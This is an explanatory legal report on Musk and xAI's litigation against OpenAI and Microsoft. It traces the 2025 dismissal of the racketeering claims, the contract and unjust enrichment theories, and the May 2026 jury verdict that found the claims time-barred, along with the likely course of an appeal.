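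Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all the racketeering claims on May 1, 2025. The claims under (a) and (b) failed because a plaintiff must show harm from the investment or the takeover itself, separate from the harm that the underlying crimes caused. Musk and xAI had alleged both kinds of harm, but not to the same plaintiff. They alleged that Musk lost his $44 million to wire fraud, while the investment and control harmed xAI. The judge noted that they had not claimed to be alter egos, whom the law should treat as one. She also quoted OpenAI's argument that a misuse of donations beginning in 2018 could hardly have harmed a company that Musk launched in 2023.

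The issue of corporate separateness also hurt Musk elsewhere in the same order, where he lost several other claims against OpenAI's for-profit entities because he had described them as alter egos of OpenAI.

The claim under (c) had a more basic flaw, because it did not connect racketeering crimes to the way the defendants ran OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that after "parroting the statutory language", Musk and xAI had alleged that the defendants exploited Musk's donations, developed valuable technology, created companies and enriched themselves. Developing technology and creating subsidiaries are not racketeering crimes, and she found that the other allegations were "not tethered to the enterprise's conduct". The conspiracy claim failed because the other racketeering claims did. She allowed Musk and xAI to amend the conspiracy claim and the claim under (c), but told them to show that the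 defendants had run OpenAI "in a manner RICO was intended to reach". She did not allow them to amend the claims under (a) and (b).

In the same order, she allowed the fraud claim to proceed based on the same emails. The two decisions are consistent because the claims have different requirements. For fraud, Musk had to allege that Altman and Brockman lied to him and that he lost money by believing them, and one lie could be enough. For racketeering, he had to allege that they then ran OpenAI through repeated wire fraud. If they deceived Musk to get OpenAI started and afterwards used his money for research, they may have committed fraud, but most of what OpenAI did with the money was ordinary business. Without this distinction, almost anyone who used two dishonest emails to raise money for a company could face triple damages.

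Musk had a reasonable answer to this. Raising money is one of the main things a charity does, so a chief executive who lies to donors is arguably running the charity through fraud. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss that argument. Her single paragraph of reasoning on § 1962(c) also does not mention the listed emails or the Supreme Court's decisions on pattern and management. But the argument is much stronger with many deceived donors than with one, and Musk still had to identify the others.

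### The second dismissal

Musk and xAI filed the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) on May 22, the judge's deadline. It put more emphasis on other victims. Its introduction states that turning a charity into a business in this way "requires lying to donors, lying to members, lying to markets", as well as to regulators and the public.

*OpenAI, Microsoft Say Musk Hasn't Fixed RICO Claims* (Koenig, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft argued the racketeering claims had not really changed. Musk's lawyers insisted that they had fixed the defects, according to MLex's *Musk defends US claims against Microsoft, OpenAI* (2025).

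Gonzalez Rogers ruled for the defendants on August 12, 2025. MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025) quotes her main reasoning, which addressed two possible bases for the alleged pattern. The first was the messages to Musk in 2015 and 2017, which she said she had already found "insufficient to show the operation of OpenAI as a fraudulent enterprise". This was clearer than her ruling in May, which had not singled out those messages. The second was the newly alleged lies, which Musk and xAI had not described in enough detail. Federal courts require a plaintiff who alleges fraud to give details such as who made each false statement, when and to whom.

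Musk could describe in detail the messages he had received, but they concerned only one victim. To show a wider pattern, he needed to describe lies told to other people, which he knew much less about.

The judge's order, as quoted by The American Bazaar, dismissed the rewritten claims "without leave to amend". Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that she dismissed three claims with prejudice that day, two of them for racketeering, and let OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk for harassment and a "sham bid" go ahead.

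The dismissal did not settle whether Altman or Brockman had committed wire fraud, because the judge ruled only on what Musk had alleged. Five months later, she quoted Brockman's private notes when she sent the fraud claims to trial. The notes would probably not have saved the racketeering claims. The passages she quoted concern whether the founders were honest with Musk, and he still lacked a detailed account of lies to anyone else.

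## The contract and unjust enrichment claims, and the jury's verdict

To win on his contract claim, Musk had to prove that Altman had broken an agreement with him, but not that Altman had lied. Unjust enrichment, his alternative claim if there was no agreement, was the only claim from the August complaint that went to a jury.

### Three versions of one deal

An express contract is one whose terms the parties state in words. Toberoff and Parkkinen alleged that Altman and Musk made one through "a series of express written correspondence in 2015". By their account, Musk would contribute money, give advice and use his reputation to recruit scientists. In return, Altman promised that OpenAI, Inc. would be a nonprofit developing AI for humanity and not for personal profit, and that its technology would be "largely open source, subject only to genuine safety considerations". OpenAI, Inc. did not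 exist for most of 2015, so the lawyers added that it had later "ratified and/or adopted" the deal. They brought the contract counts against Altman and the nonprofit but not Brockman.

An implied-in-fact contract is as binding as an express one, but the evidence for it is the parties' conduct. The complaint alleged that Altman proposed an open nonprofit and that Musk agreed, paid and recruited. It alleged that Altman then kept confirming the terms until 2020, in OpenAI's founding documents, its public announcements and his messages to Musk. Musk's lawyers pleaded this count "in the alternative", in case the emails did not amount to a contract.

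For unjust enrichment, Musk had to show only that the defendants received a benefit and unjustly kept it at his expense. Lawyers also call this claim quasi-contract, because the court acts as if the defendant had agreed to give the benefit back. Toberoff and Parkkinen brought this count against all 24 defendants.

The claims also differed in what Musk could recover. For breach of contract, he sought compensation for his losses (his gifts, his time and the harm to his reputation) and an order making OpenAI keep its promises. For unjust enrichment, he sought the defendants' gains, so $44 million in donations could support a demand for billions.

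### A promise kept until 2023

The lawyers alleged that Altman and OpenAI, Inc. broke the express contract in 2023 in six ways:

- They kept the design and training of GPT-4, GPT-4T and GPT-4o secret.
- They licensed GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft.
- They let Microsoft take a seat on the nonprofit's board.
- They put GPT-4 behind a paywall.
- They steered the nonprofit's business to companies in which Altman had a stake.
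- They were working to turn the nonprofit into a for-profit company.

Some of this happened after 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the lawyers dated the conversion plan to June 2024. Microsoft's board seat carried no vote.

In the implied contract count, Toberoff and Parkkinen conceded that "initially, Altman and OpenAI, Inc. performed their obligations" by publishing the research behind the early GPT models. This fits poorly with the fraud counts, in which they accused Altman of never meaning to keep his word. Both could be true, since someone who plans to break a promise may keep it while he loses little by it. The lawyers came close to this explanation in the unjust enrichment count, where they alleged that the defendants had "no intention of honoring those conditions once AGI was in reach". But an honest founder would also have published the research, so the concession helped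 OpenAI on the fraud claims.

The rules allowed Musk to plead alternative theories that contradicted each other, because a plaintiff often cannot know at the start which version the evidence will support. Toberoff and Parkkinen repeated all their earlier allegations at the start of each count, so the count alleging that Altman at first kept his promise also formally includes the allegation that the promise was a lie.

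They probably made the concession because of the time limit, which normally runs from the breach and in California is two years for a contract that is not in writing. Musk's August 2024 suit was in time if OpenAI first broke the deal in 2023, but years too late if it did so in March 2019 by announcing the capped-profit company.

The 2023 date could be challenged. In July 2019 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of its models and agreed not to make the model open source during that year, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk may not have known about that term. But by September 2020 he knew that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and he wrote publicly that "this does seem like the opposite of open". One of the alleged 2023 breaches was the same kind of licence for the next model.

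### The rulings of 2025

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion but called the founders' emails "highly suggestive", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Courthouse News reported that she pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, but rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" it had solicited his donations subject to specific commitments.

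Strictly speaking, the "toss-up" in that ruling was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. The judge called it "debatable" whether his emails and social media posts were a sufficient writing for either a contract or a trust, according to Firstpost. By May she was describing the toss-up more broadly, as being about whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises. That is reasonable because Musk relied on largely the same emails for both the contract and trust theories.

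On May 1, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the express contract claim without leave to amend. Both sides agreed that no single document contained a contract. Musk argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 added up to one, and she answered only that "the Court disagrees". One possible reason is that the emails quoted in the August complaint describe a shared plan but do not specify how much Musk had to give or what would happen if OpenAI changed course. Musk had also expanded the correspondence he relied on from one year to four, which made it harder to say when the two men had agreed.

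The judge let the implied contract claim proceed because Musk had adequately alleged a breach, harm, and conduct that showed an agreement. She dismissed the claim for breach of the implied duty of good faith because it repeated the contract claim, but she let him rewrite it. She also allowed the unjust enrichment claim to proceed against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft.

### How the contract claim left the case

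Gonzalez Rogers ordered Musk to choose among his overlapping theories. On October 9, 2025, he chose unjust enrichment and gave up the implied contract claim, which no court ever rejected.

The choice helped Musk because he no longer had to prove that he and Altman had reached an agreement, and he could still pursue OpenAI's gains. But he lost his claim that Microsoft had interfered with his contract. He conceded in January 2026 that this claim could not survive without a contract.

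Eight days after the election, OpenAI asked for judgment without trial on unjust enrichment as well. It argued that Musk could not base the claim on conduct for which he was already suing for fraud, that nobody had expected to pay him back, and that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers rejected all three arguments in January. She wrote that Musk's theory was that OpenAI had failed to honour an implied agreement, which was different from fraud. He could therefore drop the implied contract claim and still use the alleged agreement to show why OpenAI's gains were unjust. The expectation of payment mattered only for services, which his theory did not concern. His advice and recruiting, which had featured heavily in the August complaint, were therefore outside the claim.

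This reasoning allowed the claim to proceed but shortened its time limit from three years to two. The three-year limit applies to unjust enrichment claims based on fraud, and Musk conceded at the hearing that his was based on quasi-contract.

She did dismiss the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft, because Musk had given Microsoft nothing. That left the claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped Altman, Brockman and OpenAI breach their duties to Musk. His best evidence was a March 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, reacted to Altman's plans for a commercial venture by writing, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

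### The trial

The fraud claims were no longer in the case when jury selection began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists the three claims on the verdict form. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, of breaching a charitable trust. The unjust enrichment claim was against the same three and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that OpenAI formed in its October 2025 restructuring. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust. Both trust claims first appeared in the amended complaint of November 2024.

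Besides seeking up to $134 billion, Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and end OpenAI's for-profit status. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), the judge had reserved remedies for herself, and the nine jurors were only advising her on liability. She could have rejected their verdict, though she had said she would probably follow it.

The jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, their co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023, according to OPB.

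Much of the argument over the trust was about how specific Musk's gifts had been. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. A donation to a hospital, for example, creates one if it is for research on a particular disease but not if it is for the hospital as a whole. Musk said he had given money specifically for safe, open-source AI that would enrich nobody, while OpenAI said he had simply supported the organisation. Both descriptions fit, because safe and open AI was OpenAI's whole purpose in 2015. In January the judge had written that a gift can be specific enough even when it matches the charity's mission.

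Musk also pointed to the fortunes OpenAI's insiders had made. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, thirty times the $1 billion he had asked himself about in his 2017 notes. OpenAI replied that nobody had stolen a charity, because the nonprofit now held a stake worth about $200 billion. That is a strong argument about money, but it does not address Musk's complaint that OpenAI had stopped sharing its technology.

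Each side attacked the other's honesty. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, told the jury that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". Molo was wrong, because the jury could disbelieve Altman and still find for the defendants if it decided that Musk had sued too late.

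### When Musk knew

As with fraud, the time limit for each claim started when Musk knew, or should have known, that he could sue. If that was before the cut-off date, the claim was too late.

| Claim | Time limit | Counted back from | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 |
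| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | Three years | November 14, 2024 | November 14, 2021 |

Musk first pleaded the trust claim in November 2024, but August still counted as its filing date for the deadline. Federal rules usually treat a new claim about the same events as if the plaintiff had filed it with the original complaint. They are stricter about new defendants, which is probably why Microsoft got a later date.

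The dispute depended largely on three Microsoft investments. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, with a right to profits of up to $20 billion. It added $2 billion in March 2021, with a profit limit of $12 billion. In January 2023 it committed another $10 billion, with a profit limit of $60 billion that would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. The first two deals came before all three cut-offs, and the last came after them.

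Musk said Microsoft's first two deals had not troubled him and that the third, in 2023, was when the defendants "stole the charity". Molo called the third deal a "horse of a different color". Its size supports that distinction, since it was more than three times as large as the other two together. The profit limits give less support, because Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its money under the 2019 deal but up to six times under the 2023 deal, before the annual increases. Musk may not have known those terms, however.

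Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, kept returning to Musk's "essentially captured" post of September 2020, which was probably the most damaging evidence on timing. Musk said he had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. In the post, almost a year before the earliest cut-off, he publicly accused OpenAI of doing the opposite of staying open. The jury only had to find that Musk should have known he had a legal claim, which weakened any reply that an angry post doesn't prove he knew.

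The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the deadline, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. If the money was gone, it is hard to see how the 2023 deal could have misused it. To get around this, Musk claimed the technology and profits that his money had helped create, as he had since August 2024.

The defendants denied any wrongdoing, but they also needed to show that Musk had ample warning of the wrong he alleged. Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that the investments broke any commitment. This testimony supported Microsoft's denial that it knew of a breach, but it was also consistent with Musk's claim that he had not yet recognised one.

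### The verdict

The jury began deliberating on Monday, May 18, 2026, and reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. The jurors answered two questions on the verdict form, according to Chakraborty, because each claim against OpenAI had its own deadline. They found that Musk had missed both deadlines, so the form required them to skip everything else, including the claim against Microsoft. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) differs from Chakraborty's account, reporting that they had not got past the first question.

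Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding immediately and dismissed the claims. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. She added that substantial evidence supported it.

The jurors therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether OpenAI's gains were unjust. They also did not decide the defences of laches (the argument that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants) or unclean hands (the argument that his own misconduct should bar him from relief). They did not have to say when he should have sued, or whether he knew of his claims or only should have known.

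The verdict also did not resolve the antitrust claims, xAI's false advertising claim or OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk, which Gonzalez Rogers had reserved for the second phase of the litigation.

### The appeal

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He argued that the ruling would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf".

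Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits. But to find that he sued too late, the jurors had to look beyond the filing date and consider what he understood about OpenAI's change of direction and when he understood it. Both sides had spent much of the trial on that question.

DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal on this point would be difficult, because when Musk should have sued is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that she had given the jury the wrong legal test.

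The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) suggests that Musk had already appealed, but the article describes only his announcement on X. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that he has filed an appeal or asked Gonzalez Rogers for a new trial, and no known ruling from the Ninth Circuit. The unfinished second phase may be one reason, since a party usually has to wait for a final judgment on all claims before appealing, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.
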